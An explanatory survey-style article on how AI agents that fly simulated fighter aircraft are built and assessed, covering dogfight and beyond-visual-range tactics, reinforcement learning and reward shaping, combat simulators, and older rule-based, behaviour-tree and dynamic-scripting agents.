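# AI agents that fly simulated combat aircraft: how they are built and how their behaviour is assessed

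## What these agents are and what they are for

An air combat agent is a program that flies a fighter aircraft in a simulation. Until the fight ends, it repeatedly receives a description of the situation, such as its speed and height and the position of an enemy, and chooses what its aircraft does next. Armed forces have long used simpler programs of this kind to fill training exercises with simulated friendly and hostile aircraft, known as *computer-generated forces*. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the underlying algorithms back to the 1950s. The agent it describes, built at the American arms company Lockheed Martin, competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights that ended in 2020. Programmers traditionally built agents by interviewing pilots and turning the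 answers into rules, but many newer agents learn by trial and error.

### A dogfight

Air combat takes two forms, depending on whether the pilots can see each other. On a clear day the naked eye can pick out a fighter at roughly 12 km, depending on its size, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024). Pilots call a fight inside that distance a dogfight, or combat within visual range, and a fight outside it combat beyond visual range (BVR). The boundary is not sharp, and a fight that starts with missiles at long range can end as a dogfight.

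A dogfight often begins with a *merge*, in which the two aircraft pass close to each other. Each pilot then turns hard to point the nose at the other aircraft. If both turn across the other's tail, they chase each other around two separate circles, and the aircraft that turns more degrees per second gains an advantage. If one pilot reverses so that they turn nose to nose, the aircraft with the tighter turn gains the advantage. Naval Air Training Command's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), a textbook for US Navy student pilots, explains both cases and supplies most of the vocabulary that follows.

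A pilot can judge how the fight is going from two angles. One is measured from the pilot's nose to the opponent, and the other from the opponent's tail to the pilot. When both are zero, the pilot is directly behind the opponent and pointing straight at it. When both are 180 degrees, the positions are reversed.

The pursuer steers mainly by choosing where to point relative to the target:

- In *lead pursuit* the nose points ahead of the opponent. The distance shrinks fast, but so does the time left to slow down.
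- In *pure pursuit* the nose points at the opponent.
- In *lag pursuit* the nose points behind the opponent. The pursuer uses this to control distance and closing speed, and loses the advantage by holding it too long.

Lead pursuit is tempting but dangerous, because a pursuer who holds it too long flies through the opponent's flight path at close range, which pilots call an overshoot. If the opponent then reverses its turn, the pursuer may end up in front. A safer goal is the *control zone*, a cone-like region 2,000 to 4,000 feet (about 600 to 1,200 m) behind the opponent, 20 degrees wide at the near end and 40 at the far end. A pursuer who arrives there with distance, angle and closing speed under control keeps the positional advantage whatever the opponent does.

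All this turning uses up *energy*, which is pilots' term for height and airspeed taken together. Per unit of weight it equals h + v²/2g, where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft can therefore exchange speed for height. If thrust and drag cancel out, slowing from 250 to 200 metres per second in a climb gains it about 1,150 m. A very hard turn uses up energy and gains only a better angle. Pilots accept this loss to take a shot or to spoil one, but they must then continue the fight in a slower aircraft.

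The *weapon engagement zone* is the region in which a weapon can hit its target. In the AlphaDogfight simulator it was a cone two degrees wide, reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of the aircraft's nose. The simulator reduced the health of an opponent inside the cone instead of firing bullets. The rate of damage fell linearly from 1 unit per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet, and was 0.4 at 2,000 feet, the near edge of the control zone. An agent therefore has to weigh holding a position where the defender cannot shake it off against moving closer to do damage faster.

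### An engagement beyond visual range

At longer distances, radar, missiles and timing mostly decide the outcome. In *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) reduce a pilot's behaviour to four states in a program for the Brazilian Air Force's simulator, which roughly outline an engagement. On *combat air patrol*, a fighter circles near the place it defends. When its radar, or an ally's radar over a data link, detects an enemy, the pilot *commits* and goes on the offensive. If the danger grows too great, the pilot *aborts* and turns away. If a sensor detects an incoming missile, the pilot *breaks*, making a sudden diving turn.

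The missile shot takes place within the commit phase. The pilot manoeuvres into position and launches. The missile flies towards the target, often with updates from the launching aircraft, until it can guide itself over the last stretch. Missiles with their own radar need less of this support, though it still helps.

Here the weapon engagement zone changes size with the height, speed and direction of both aircraft, rather than being a fixed cone. *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes three limits that matter to the pilot. At *maximum range* the missile can just reach a target that flies on without manoeuvring. Inside the *no-escape range* it should hit even a target that turns away as hard as it can, though manoeuvres and countermeasures sometimes still work. Below *minimum range* the fuze does not have time to arm.

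Most of the difficulty lies between the maximum and the no-escape range. An early shot gives the target room to turn and make the missile waste its energy. Waiting makes a hit more likely, but by then the shooter has probably flown into the enemy's zone as well. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), which presents an open-source simulator for training agents, adds other decisions, such as whether a radar track is good enough to act on, how to share out a handful of missiles, and how to save energy for the escape. Many of these choices are irreversible, and their results arrive much later than in a dogfight, where a pilot who turns the wrong way usually finds out within seconds.

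### Observation, action, policy and reward

Any agent of this kind receives an *observation* of the situation and chooses an *action* using its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the training environment returns a number called the *reward*, which is a learning agent's only measure of good and bad behaviour.

Two agents that both "fly an F-16" may do very different jobs. The agent of Pope and colleagues moved the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second, and it received the opponent's exact position. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the policy chose from 4,050 commands, each combining a change of heading, height and speed with a decision on whether to fire, and a conventional autopilot flew the aircraft. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026),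 the policy chose only a heading and an airspeed and held each choice for about five seconds. A result from one of these agents is weak evidence about the others unless the reader knows which parts of the flying each policy controlled.

A policy can be a list of if-then rules, but in most recent work it is a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's outputs. Three-quarters of the work that Gorton and colleagues surveyed used a neural network.

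*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way of adjusting those weights. It looks for the policy π that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible chance events and opponent actions.

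As an invented example, suppose a pursuer has three steps left and must choose between lead and lag pursuit. Lead pursuit earns 3 points for a quick shot in the first step and nothing in the second. In the third step, there is a 0.7 probability that the opponent reverses its turn and gets behind the pursuer, who then loses 5 points, and a 0.3 probability that the pursuer gains 5 points. The third step is worth 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2 on average. Lag pursuit earns nothing in the first step, 1 point for reaching the control zone in the second, and 4 points for a steady shot in the third. Let γ be 0.9.

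| Choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead pursuit | 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−2) = 1.38 |
| Lag pursuit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.14 |

The agent should choose lag pursuit. If γ is 0.3, however, lead pursuit scores higher, by 2.82 to 0.66, because the agent gives the overshoot very little weight. Real systems also need a carefully chosen γ. Pope and colleagues used 0.99, but at 50 decisions a second, even that gives a reward ten seconds away less than 1 per cent of its full weight.

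The better choice also depends on the opponent. With γ back at 0.9, lead pursuit is better if the opponent reverses less than about 36 per cent of the time. An agent that trains only against clumsy opponents will learn a habit that earns it more reward in training but gets it shot down by a good opponent. The common remedy is *self-play*, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This method suits a duel, which *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

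The single point for reaching the control zone is an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning before the result of a fight is known. Without shaping, an agent may never start to learn. The AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded only damage, so a beginner that never got its opponent into a two-degree cone would receive no reward to learn from. The Lockheed Martin team added rewards for pointing at the opponent and for closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low. The drawback is that the reward then reflects the designers' opinions about good flying, including anything they left out. The rewards for two of the team's policies had no term for getting behind the opponent's tail, and those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

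### What people want them for

Whether a head-on attack is a fault depends on what the agent is for. Gorton and colleagues sorted the literature into 24 groups of related studies and listed the intended use of each. Thirteen groups are for pilot training, seven for uncrewed combat aircraft, two each for developing tactics and for mission planning, and one each for an F-16 autopilot and for testing new military concepts. The total is 26 because two groups have two uses each. Operations analysis, the study of how forces and plans would fare in combat, is not among the listed uses.

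These figures describe early 2024 and are skewed. The survey covered only work in English, and its focus on *realistic* behaviour favours work on training. *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training* (Strand, Gorton and Bråthen, 2025), a paper by the same authors, deals with training alone.

An agent that flies an uncrewed aircraft should win, but it doesn't need to fly like a person. Unusual manoeuvres are welcome if they work and stay within the limits that commanders set. All seven groups with this aim studied dogfights, and five studied nothing else. Dogfights are convenient for researchers because "shoot and don't get shot" makes a simple reward, but real air combat has moved to longer distances.

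A training opponent should teach, and winning more often does not make an agent better at that. An unbeatable opponent may teach very little. Instructors complain that present computer-generated forces are so predictable that instructors take over many of their functions by hand. They need an opponent whose aggression they can adjust to suit the lesson and the student. Pilots also want different things from the opponent at different stages of training.

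People who develop tactics give the agent few restrictions and hope it finds a tactic no pilot has thought of. The weak point of this approach is the simulator, because the agent can just as easily find a trick that works only against the simulator's simplified model of a missile.

Mission planners and operations analysts use *constructive simulations*, in which software makes the decisions for the units on every side. They use them to predict how an engagement might go and to compare courses of action, which are complete plans with routes, timing and conditions for turning back. For this the agent should resemble the force it represents, including its bad habits. The Brazilian engagement study of 2021 shows how such habits can be represented as program settings. It ran 3,729 simulated fights of two aircraft against two, varying, among other things, how much risk a pilot would accept and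 at what point in the weapon engagement zone the pilot had orders to fire. Planners will overestimate a plan's risk if the enemy agent flies better than the real enemy would, and underestimate it if the agent flies worse. These errors are hard to detect because a high win rate does not reveal them and there is little to check the agent against. As Dantas and colleagues point out, real combat beyond visual range is rare and has left few records.

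## The simulated world: aircraft, sensors, weapons and scenarios

An agent learns only from the world that its simulator computes. It has no incentive to avoid hard turns if the simulated aircraft loses no speed in them, and it never learns to search for a lost target if the simulated radar never loses one.

### One step of a simulation

A simulator moves time forward in small steps. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a dogfighting environment, built by a Swiss group, in which each step covers a hundredth of a second. One step goes roughly like this:

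1. The simulator holds the *state*, which includes the position, speed and heading of every aircraft and the angles and distances between them.
2. Each agent receives its observation. Here a policy that steers an aircraft sees only its own aircraft and the nearest enemy.
3. The policy chooses an action by setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle and deciding whether to fire the cannon.
4. A flight dynamics program calculates how the aircraft moves in response.
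5. If an agent has fired at an enemy inside its weapon engagement zone, a random draw decides whether the shot destroys it.
6. The simulator returns a reward and the next state, and the cycle starts again.

Many training environments run this loop through Gymnasium, a standard Python interface with one command to start a fight and another to advance it by one step. Researchers can then change the simulator without rewriting the learning program.

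An agent can make decisions less often than the simulator updates the physics. In BVR Sim, the open-source simulator by Sun and Tan, the policy normally decides every 0.4 seconds while the flight model advances by at most 0.02 seconds at a time, so each decision covers at least 20 steps of flight.

### How the aircraft moves

The simplest simulators keep every aircraft at one height. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier environment of this kind from the Swiss group, with aircraft modelled loosely on the French Rafale fighter. The environment defined each aircraft by a few limits, such as its turn rate and speed. The more agile of two types could turn at up to 5 degrees per second and fly at 100 to 900 knots (about 185 to 1,670 km/h).

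The radius of a turn is speed divided by turn rate. At 5 degrees per second, the radius is about 5.3 km at top speed and 0.6 km at the lowest speed. With only these limits, an aircraft can slow down to tighten its turn without reducing its turn rate. An agent can learn the geometry of pursuit in this simulation, but not how to exchange height for speed, because the simulation doesn't include height.

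A model with *six degrees of freedom* follows the aircraft's movement along three axes and its rotation about three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). In textbook form, it solves two equations at every step:

$$m\dot{\mathbf v} = \mathbf F_{\text{air}} + \mathbf F_{\text{thrust}} + m\mathbf g, \qquad \mathbf I\dot{\boldsymbol\omega} + \boldsymbol\omega\times(\mathbf I\boldsymbol\omega) = \mathbf M$$

The first equation gives the change in velocity **v** from the aircraft's mass m, the forces of air and engine, and gravity. The second gives the change in rotation **ω** from the turning forces **M** and how the aircraft's mass is distributed, **I**. The simulation needs no special rule to make the aircraft lose energy in a hard turn, because the turn requires more lift, which increases drag.

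JSBSim, an open-source program, does these calculations for many air combat simulators. It reads the data for each aircraft from a file, so its accuracy depends on that file. The Swiss environment of 2025 uses it to simulate F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks. The A-4 is slower than the F-16 but handles well at low altitude. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes Tunnel, a smaller alternative that puts the F-16's flight dynamics into Gymnasium. Tunnel is meant to let researchers adapt a task in days rather than months.

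Many agents have flown only in two-dimensional simulations. Of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed, nine simulated motion in two dimensions, 14 in three and one in both.

### What the agent controls

An agent that controls the stick and throttle directly can in principle discover any manoeuvre the flight model allows, including ones that no autopilot designer thought of. But it first has to learn to stay in the air, and early in training it may crash before it learns anything about tactics.

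If the agent instead commands heading, height and speed, an autopilot flies the aircraft from the start, so training can concentrate on when to turn, shoot and retreat. But the agent can only fly as well as the autopilot. In BVR Sim, one command can request a change of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 m in height and 80 m/s in speed. It cannot specify a roll, so the agent cannot directly order a barrel roll.

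The autopilot also affects the results. When Sun and Tan put a policy trained on the F-16 into an F-22, it won 80 per cent of its fights with autopilot settings made for the F-22 and none with the F-16's settings.

A comparison of open simulators shows that a small difference in the interface can limit what an agent learns. BVR Gym accepts commands for heading, height and throttle but fires missiles automatically, so its agents cannot learn when to shoot. B-ACE lets the agent fire and choose how hard to turn, but it uses its own flight model instead of JSBSim.

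### Guns and missiles

The Swiss environment of 2025 represents the cannon as a cone 3.5 km long and 8 degrees wide. A target inside the cone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. Taken literally, at 100 steps a second, this gives a target under continuous fire less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving three steps, or 0.03 seconds.

The cone is also wide, at about 490 m across at its far end, compared with about 32 m for the much shorter cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Damage in those trials built up over time, so an agent had to hold its aim. A Swiss agent can win by pointing its nose roughly at the enemy for an instant, and from nearly four times as far away, so the control zone behind the opponent matters much less.

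Such a weapon also makes a head-on pass risky. If both aircraft fire in the same step and the two draws are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that both die. The reward discourages such passes. The attack policy earns up to 10 points for a kill from behind but only 1 for a kill from the front, and loses 5 if it is shot down. When these agents manoeuvre onto an opponent's tail, the reward may explain it better than the weapon does.

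Selmonaj and colleagues left out missiles because their range and guidance could let an agent destroy its enemy from far away, leaving it little reason to learn dogfighting. They acknowledge that they do not know whether their method would work with long-range weapons.

Simulators of longer-range combat have to calculate the missile's flight. Along the flight path, the equations of BVR Sim's generic missile reduce to

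$$m\frac{dV}{dt} = T - D - mg\sin\theta, \qquad D = \tfrac12\rho V^2 C S$$

where V is speed, T thrust, D drag, θ the angle of climb, ρ the density of the air, C the drag coefficient and S a reference area. After the motor burns out, T is zero and the missile slows down, more gradually in the thin air at height. In this model C depends only on the Mach number, the missile's speed relative to that of sound. A hard turn therefore adds no drag of its own, although it would in reality. A target that dodges can make the missile fly further, but it cannot make the missile pay the full price of turning. Agents may learn to dodge differently as a result.

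Simulating a complete missile flight every time an agent or pilot needs the weapon engagement zone would be slow, so engineers usually simulate many launches beforehand, store the results in a table and interpolate between them. A learned model can replace the table. A Brazilian group, which also produced PoKER, trained a neural network on more than 50,000 simulated launches to estimate a missile's maximum range.

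PoKER estimates the probability of a kill instead of a fixed boundary. Dantas and colleagues simulated launches at targets that might turn by different amounts and after different delays. They converted each miss distance into a probability that the warhead would destroy the target, then trained a model to predict that probability from the conditions at launch. This is more useful than a boundary when a shot is possible but uncertain. However, any errors in the simulated missile or in the assumptions about how targets react also affect the estimate, and outsiders cannot check the missile model because access to it is restricted.

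### BVR Sim

Sun and Tan released BVR Sim in August 2026, and anyone can download and change it. It includes six fighter families: the F-15, F-16, F/A-18, F-22, F-4 and Swedish Viggen. A scenario file sets each aircraft's starting position, radar, autopilot settings and missiles, so different types can fight in the same battle.

Each simulated aircraft keeps track of the enemies it has detected, its radar locks and any missile threats. The agent receives the situation as a table with one row of 40 numbers for each aircraft or missile. It decides whether to fire, but the simulator chooses the target and the weapon. The agent therefore cannot learn to divide targets among a team unless researchers extend the interface.

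Some scripted opponents fly straight or move at random. Others act as aggressive, tactical or "standoff" pilots, and one follows a logic of mutual destruction. Researchers can use these opponents early in an agent's training, as a fixed standard for comparing agents, or as examples for an agent to imitate.

The simulator has a Python version, which is easier to inspect and modify, and a faster C++ version. Sun and Tan timed both on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor, using F-16s that carried six missiles each.

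| Aircraft per side | Python, steps per second | C++, steps per second | C++, simulated seconds per real second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 261 | 104 |
| 2 | 51 | 144 | 57 |
| 4 | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| 8 | 10 | 42 | 17 |
| 10 | 8 | 55 | 22 |

The C++ version's speed with ten aircraft per side varied so much between runs that its apparent gain over the speed with eight means little. Sun and Tan's two-against-two training runs lasted about 22.5 million steps. At the measured speeds, one copy of the simulator would take about 44 hours to run that many steps in C++ and five days in Python, not counting the time for learning.

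BVR Sim uses simplified public data for radars and missiles. Its treatment of electronic warfare, communications, weather, countermeasures and hiding behind terrain is incomplete. The evidence for its missile model is also limited. The paper reports one test launch, in which a different guidance method cut the time to hit from 36 to 28 seconds, and calls it a sanity check because the detailed record no longer exists.

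### Simulators for armed forces

Most research groups build their own simulator. Fifteen of the 24 in the survey by Gorton and colleagues did so for at least part of their work, and no more than three groups used the same simulator. This makes results hard to compare. Dantas and colleagues could not compare their agents directly with earlier ones because most of the earlier agents ran in closed simulators.

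*ASA* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the Aerospace Simulation Environment (ASA), which the Brazilian Air Force's Institute for Advanced Studies has developed since 2018. It simulates radars, data links, missiles and the warning receivers that detect enemy radar. An analyst can prepare one scenario, list hundreds of variations and spread the runs across many computers. Only authorised users have access, although the institute plans to share part of the code with selected organisations. AsaGym, the add-on that connects ASA to learning programs, is public but of limited use without ASA.

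The American counterpart is the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), managed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). According to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, US government agencies and eligible defence companies can use it free under an agreement. They receive the source code and can connect it to machine-learning programs in Python. A US Air Force tender notice, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *USAF Solicitation*, also mentions international partners among the users. AFRL's handout *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) emphasises that simulated units can act on what their sensors detect rather than on the true situation, which allows for the "fog of war".

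*Command: Modern Operations* is a wargame sold to the public, and players can write their own combat AIs in its scripting language, according to Matrix Games' *Command* page. A separate Professional Edition is for military and industrial users, and Matrix Pro Sims' *Command* page lists the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin among them. The UK Ministry of Defence has bought the Professional Edition for wargaming and analysis.

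In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) used the wargame as a research simulator. They call it "high-fidelity" because it represents individual aircraft, sensors and weapons from a public database. This does not mean its aerodynamics are accurate. Their program makes the game wait between commands and builds each new mission automatically. They also switched off the game's automatic return to base because it would have hidden plans that left an aircraft short of fuel.

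The number of decisions an agent makes per second of running time matters more for learning than the number of minutes simulated. Command simulates half an hour of flight in three to four seconds, far faster than BVR Sim, but the policy of Bagci and colleagues makes only one decision per mission. It therefore gets one example to learn from in the time that a BVR Sim agent gets several hundred.

Some military simulators are unsuitable for training agents. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained agents in their JSBSim environment and then connected them to VR-Forces, a commercial defence simulator in which people can fly with or against them. The agents can send VR-Forces either the aircraft's position as calculated by JSBSim or only their commands. If they send only commands, VR-Forces calculates the movement, and the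 aircraft may not respond as it did in training.

### Kinds of scenario

A reader can tell what an agent had to do in a scenario from the distance of the fight, the number of aircraft, the mission and the information available. The last row of the table comes from one of the five scenarios that Bagci and colleagues built in Command.

| Scenario | Range | Aircraft | Mission | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
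| AlphaDogfight Trials | Dogfight | 1 against 1 | Destroy the opponent | Opponent's exact position |
| Swiss environment, 2025 | Dogfight | 3 against 3 in team training | Destroy the other team | Own aircraft and a few nearby ones |
| AsaGym | Beyond visual range | 2 against 2 | Defend a point | Shared picture of all four aircraft |
| Command, "Long Reach" | Long range, against ground defences | 4 attackers | Bomb ammunition stores | Believed positions, one with a typical error of 30 km |

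In the 2024 survey, 11 of the 24 groups of studies covered only dogfights, eight covered only longer-range combat, four covered both and one covered single manoeuvres. Eight of the 24 groups trained several agents together. The missions included patrol, reconnaissance, escape and attacks on air defences. The agent could operate its radar in only three groups.

### What simple scenarios leave untested

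With perfect information, an agent never has to search for an enemy, doubt a report or guess where a lost contact has gone. It may not need a memory either. Gorton and colleagues describe a dogfighting study in which adding memory to the neural network helped, especially when the agent could not see everything. Perfect information also removes deception. In half the runs of another Command scenario by Bagci and colleagues, two missile sites keep their radars off until the attackers are close. An agent that always knew about these sites could plan around them, so a planner would learn little about a real defence from its success.

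Tests that give an agent exact positions also cannot show how quickly its performance would fall as sensor errors grew. At the far end of the AlphaDogfight cone, the edge is only 16 m from the centre line. If a sensor placed an opponent at that range 20 m to one side, an agent that aimed perfectly at the reported position would miss.

If every fight starts from the same positions, an agent can succeed with a routine that works only from those positions. Most of the surveyed studies vary the starting positions or speeds for this reason, and the Swiss environment places its aircraft at random. AsaGym varies the starting distance from 20 to 60 nautical miles (37 to 111 km). However, its fights always start head-on and stay at 25,000 feet (7,600 m), so the agent never starts with an enemy behind or above it.

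The conditions that end a scenario can be just as restrictive. An AsaGym fight stops as soon as any aircraft is lost, so the policy never practises fighting on without its wingman. It also stops when a built-in rule takes over, for example to react to a threat. The results therefore measure how well the policy manoeuvres for advantage, but not whether it could survive the enemy's response.

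## Agents built from rules, search or pilots' demonstrations

Programs could beat experienced pilots in simulated dogfights decades before deep reinforcement learning. These older designs still matter, partly because a person can often find out why such an agent acted as it did.

### Trying manoeuvres and scoring the results

NASA's Langley Research Center wanted a computer opponent that would fly the same way every time, so that differences between human pilots would not affect its studies of aircraft. Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975) describe the resulting program in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*. They first considered giving it a set of textbook manoeuvres and rules for when to use each, but the textbook descriptions were too vague to program, and fighter pilots told them that textbook manoeuvres are rarely completed in a dogfight.

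Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML) instead makes a new decision every half-second to two seconds:

1. It fits a curve through three past positions of the opponent and extends the curve, typically by two to four seconds.
2. It lists a few trial manoeuvres. An aircraft that is already turning can continue the turn, turn as hard as possible at a slightly different bank angle, or fly straight.
3. It predicts where each manoeuvre would put its own aircraft at the end of the same period.
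4. It scores each predicted situation with 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent is in front, whether the opponent is visible and whether either aircraft could fire.
5. It flies the manoeuvre with the highest score until the next decision.

The score is a weighted sum:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i a_i$$

Here a_i is 1 if the answer to question i is favourable and 0 if it is not, and w_i is the question's weight. The weights were usually all 1, so the program counted favourable answers. An extra question subtracted 13 points if a manoeuvre would end below 300 feet (about 90 m). A manoeuvre with 12 favourable answers that ended too low would therefore score −1 and lose to a safe one with none.

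In December 1973 an earlier version of AML, with 12 questions, flew against two people in simulated F-4s. The aircraft that spent longer behind its opponent, with the opponent in front of it, won the fight. AML won nine fights, lost four and drew two against a Navy pilot who had flown about 150 missions over Vietnam. Against a NASA engineer with long practice in the simulator, it won ten, lost three and drew one.

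These scores overstate the program's skill. It won one fight against the Navy pilot by 0.08 seconds, and five of those 15 fights ended early because the pilot's aircraft went into a spin. AML's aircraft could not spin, because the program calculated its rotation directly from the desired flight path instead of moving the control surfaces. It could also roll fast in a hard turn at low speed, where an F-4 pilot risks losing control. But this unfair handling probably doesn't fully explain the scores. *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* (Hankins, 1979) tested two later versions, one with a very complete aerodynamic model, and both did extremely well against highly trained US fighter pilots.

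AML is easy to inspect because it can print the score of every trial manoeuvre. After a defeat, an analyst can see whether the program scored the best manoeuvre too low or did not have it on its list. Adapting it to another aircraft requires only new performance data, but the program took years to build. In its first tests against people, in 1972, its aircraft moved jerkily, sometimes flew straight without reacting to the opponent, and often became too slow to manoeuvre.

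A sudden reversal can also defeat AML, because it assumes that the opponent will continue along the same curve. *Game theory for automated maneuvering during air-to-air combat* describes a program that instead scores combinations of both aircraft's manoeuvres. NASA's Ames Research Center used that program as an opponent for helicopter pilots in a simulator. *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) reports on continuing efforts to improve AML.

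### Rules, goals and plans

Dogfighting is a small part of a pilot's job, so the developers of TacAir-Soar, who began work in 1992, wanted a program that could also meet other aircraft at a set time, follow a route, talk on the radio and accept new orders in flight. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that the US military flew with fixed-wing aircraft. It flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour exercise in 1997.

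TacAir-Soar breaks each goal into smaller ones. To bomb an airfield, for example, an agent may first have to reach a meeting point, which requires holding a certain heading and speed. If-then rules select the next action based on the situation and the current goals. When an enemy fighter appears, other rules can make self-defence the priority.

That ordering of goals caused trouble in a five-day US Air Force exercise in July 1998, in which the program flew more than 200 sorties alongside pilots in simulators. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that in the first two days the program's aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did, but neglected their own missions to chase enemy fighters. As the trainees improved, the program's aircraft had less fighting to do, and by the end of the week they almost always reached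 their targets.

Nielsen worked for the company that supplied the program, and the paper gives only weak evidence that the program behaved like a person. One pilot who had lost sight of the flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance. This suggests that the aircraft looked realistic in steady flight, but shows little about its decisions in combat. Observers also noticed jerky corrections at close range.

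The rules can be inspected, and the developers linked them to the doctrine and pilot interviews they came from. Users could also examine an agent's decisions as it made them, but pilots and other experts still found it hard to tell what information a decision was based on, so the developers added a display of the agent's picture of the situation.

Building an agent from rules takes years of interviewing, writing and testing, and even then the rules can be too literal. In a second exercise that year, a pilot's imprecise orders sent a TacAir-Soar wingman out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn back, it kept its course and requested an authentication code, as the procedures for unknown orders required.

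In the 1990s, Australian defence researchers used a similar approach to model whole air mission teams. Their agents had beliefs about the situation, goals, and a library of plans, each marked with the goal it served and the beliefs that made it suitable. Suppose a pair of fighters detects two intruders. The belief that intruders are approaching creates the goal of intercepting them, and the agents select a plan in which the leader attacks from the left and the wingman from the right. If the wingman is shot down, the plan no longer fits the leader's beliefs, and the leader switches to a plan for one aircraft.

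An analyst can trace any action to a plan, a goal and a belief, and can test a new tactic by changing one plan. However, someone has to write a plan for every situation that matters. Agents in a team can also fail to coordinate if their beliefs differ, for instance because only one has detected a second intruder.

### A behaviour tree for an interception from behind

A *behaviour tree* arranges conditions and actions so that designers can add or replace a branch without rewriting the rest. The program runs through the tree many times during a flight. Each branch returns success, failure or "running", which means it needs more time. A *sequence* runs its branches in order until one fails. A *fallback* runs its branches in order until one succeeds or is running. A *parallel* node runs all its branches at once.

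Gorton and colleagues use the example of a stern conversion, in which a fighter approaches a target and then turns in behind it. Their tree starts with a parallel node, so the fighter matches the target's speed and height while a third branch steers. In a simplified version, the steering branch could be a fallback with these options:

1. If the fighter has reached the turning point, turn in behind the target.
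2. If the fighter is far enough to one side of the target's path, fly on towards the turning point.
3. Otherwise, steer away from the target's path to make room for the turn.

At first the conditions for options 1 and 2 both fail, so the fighter steers away. When it has enough room, option 2 takes over. At the turning point option 1 takes over, and the fighter turns in.

This small tree can fail during the turn, which uses up the sideways distance that the fighter has just gained. If the condition for option 1 becomes false as soon as the fighter leaves the turning point, the program falls back to option 3 and the fighter turns away again. The designer has to add a condition that keeps the turn going once it has begun. The designer could spot this mistake immediately in a log of the active branches, but a large tree has many places for such mistakes.

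Writing the tree also takes a lot of work, and developers can lose important knowledge between the interviews with pilots and the finished code. Two of the groups that Gorton and colleagues surveyed used evolutionary algorithms to develop behaviour trees instead of relying on hand-written ones.

Behaviour trees remain in use. In the Brazilian Air Force's ASA simulator, as Dantas and colleagues described it in 2026, a behaviour tree controls each aircraft. Its branches cover collision avoidance, reactions to threats, patrol, formation flying and return to base. In the group's reinforcement-learning experiments, the learned policy replaced only the branch for engaging the enemy, so the group could test a learned tactic while keeping the parts of the agent that already worked and that people could read.

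### Dynamic scripting

Toubman, a Dutch researcher, told the military journal *Militaire Spectator* that an aircraft flown by a fixed script always moves in the same way, so training against it soon becomes boring and ineffective. In *Calculated Moves* (2020), Toubman tried to solve this with *dynamic scripting*, a method from video games that assembles a new script for each fight from a stock of hand-written rules.

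Each rule has a weight, and rules with larger weights are more likely to enter the script. After the fight, the program raises the weights of the rules it used if they worked well and lowers them if they worked badly. It then adjusts the other weights so that the total stays the same.

In an invented example, five rules each have a weight of 20, and a script has room for two of them. The program draws rules A and B, and the agent wins. If a win adds 6 to the weight of each rule used, the other three rules must lose 4 each to keep the total at 100.

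| Rule | In the script? | Weight before | Weight after a win | Weight after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| B | Yes | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| C | No | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| D | No | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| E | No | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the win, the probability that rule A appears in the next script rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Rule B's probability rises by the same amount even if the rule contributed nothing to the victory, so the program needs many fights to identify which rules are useful.

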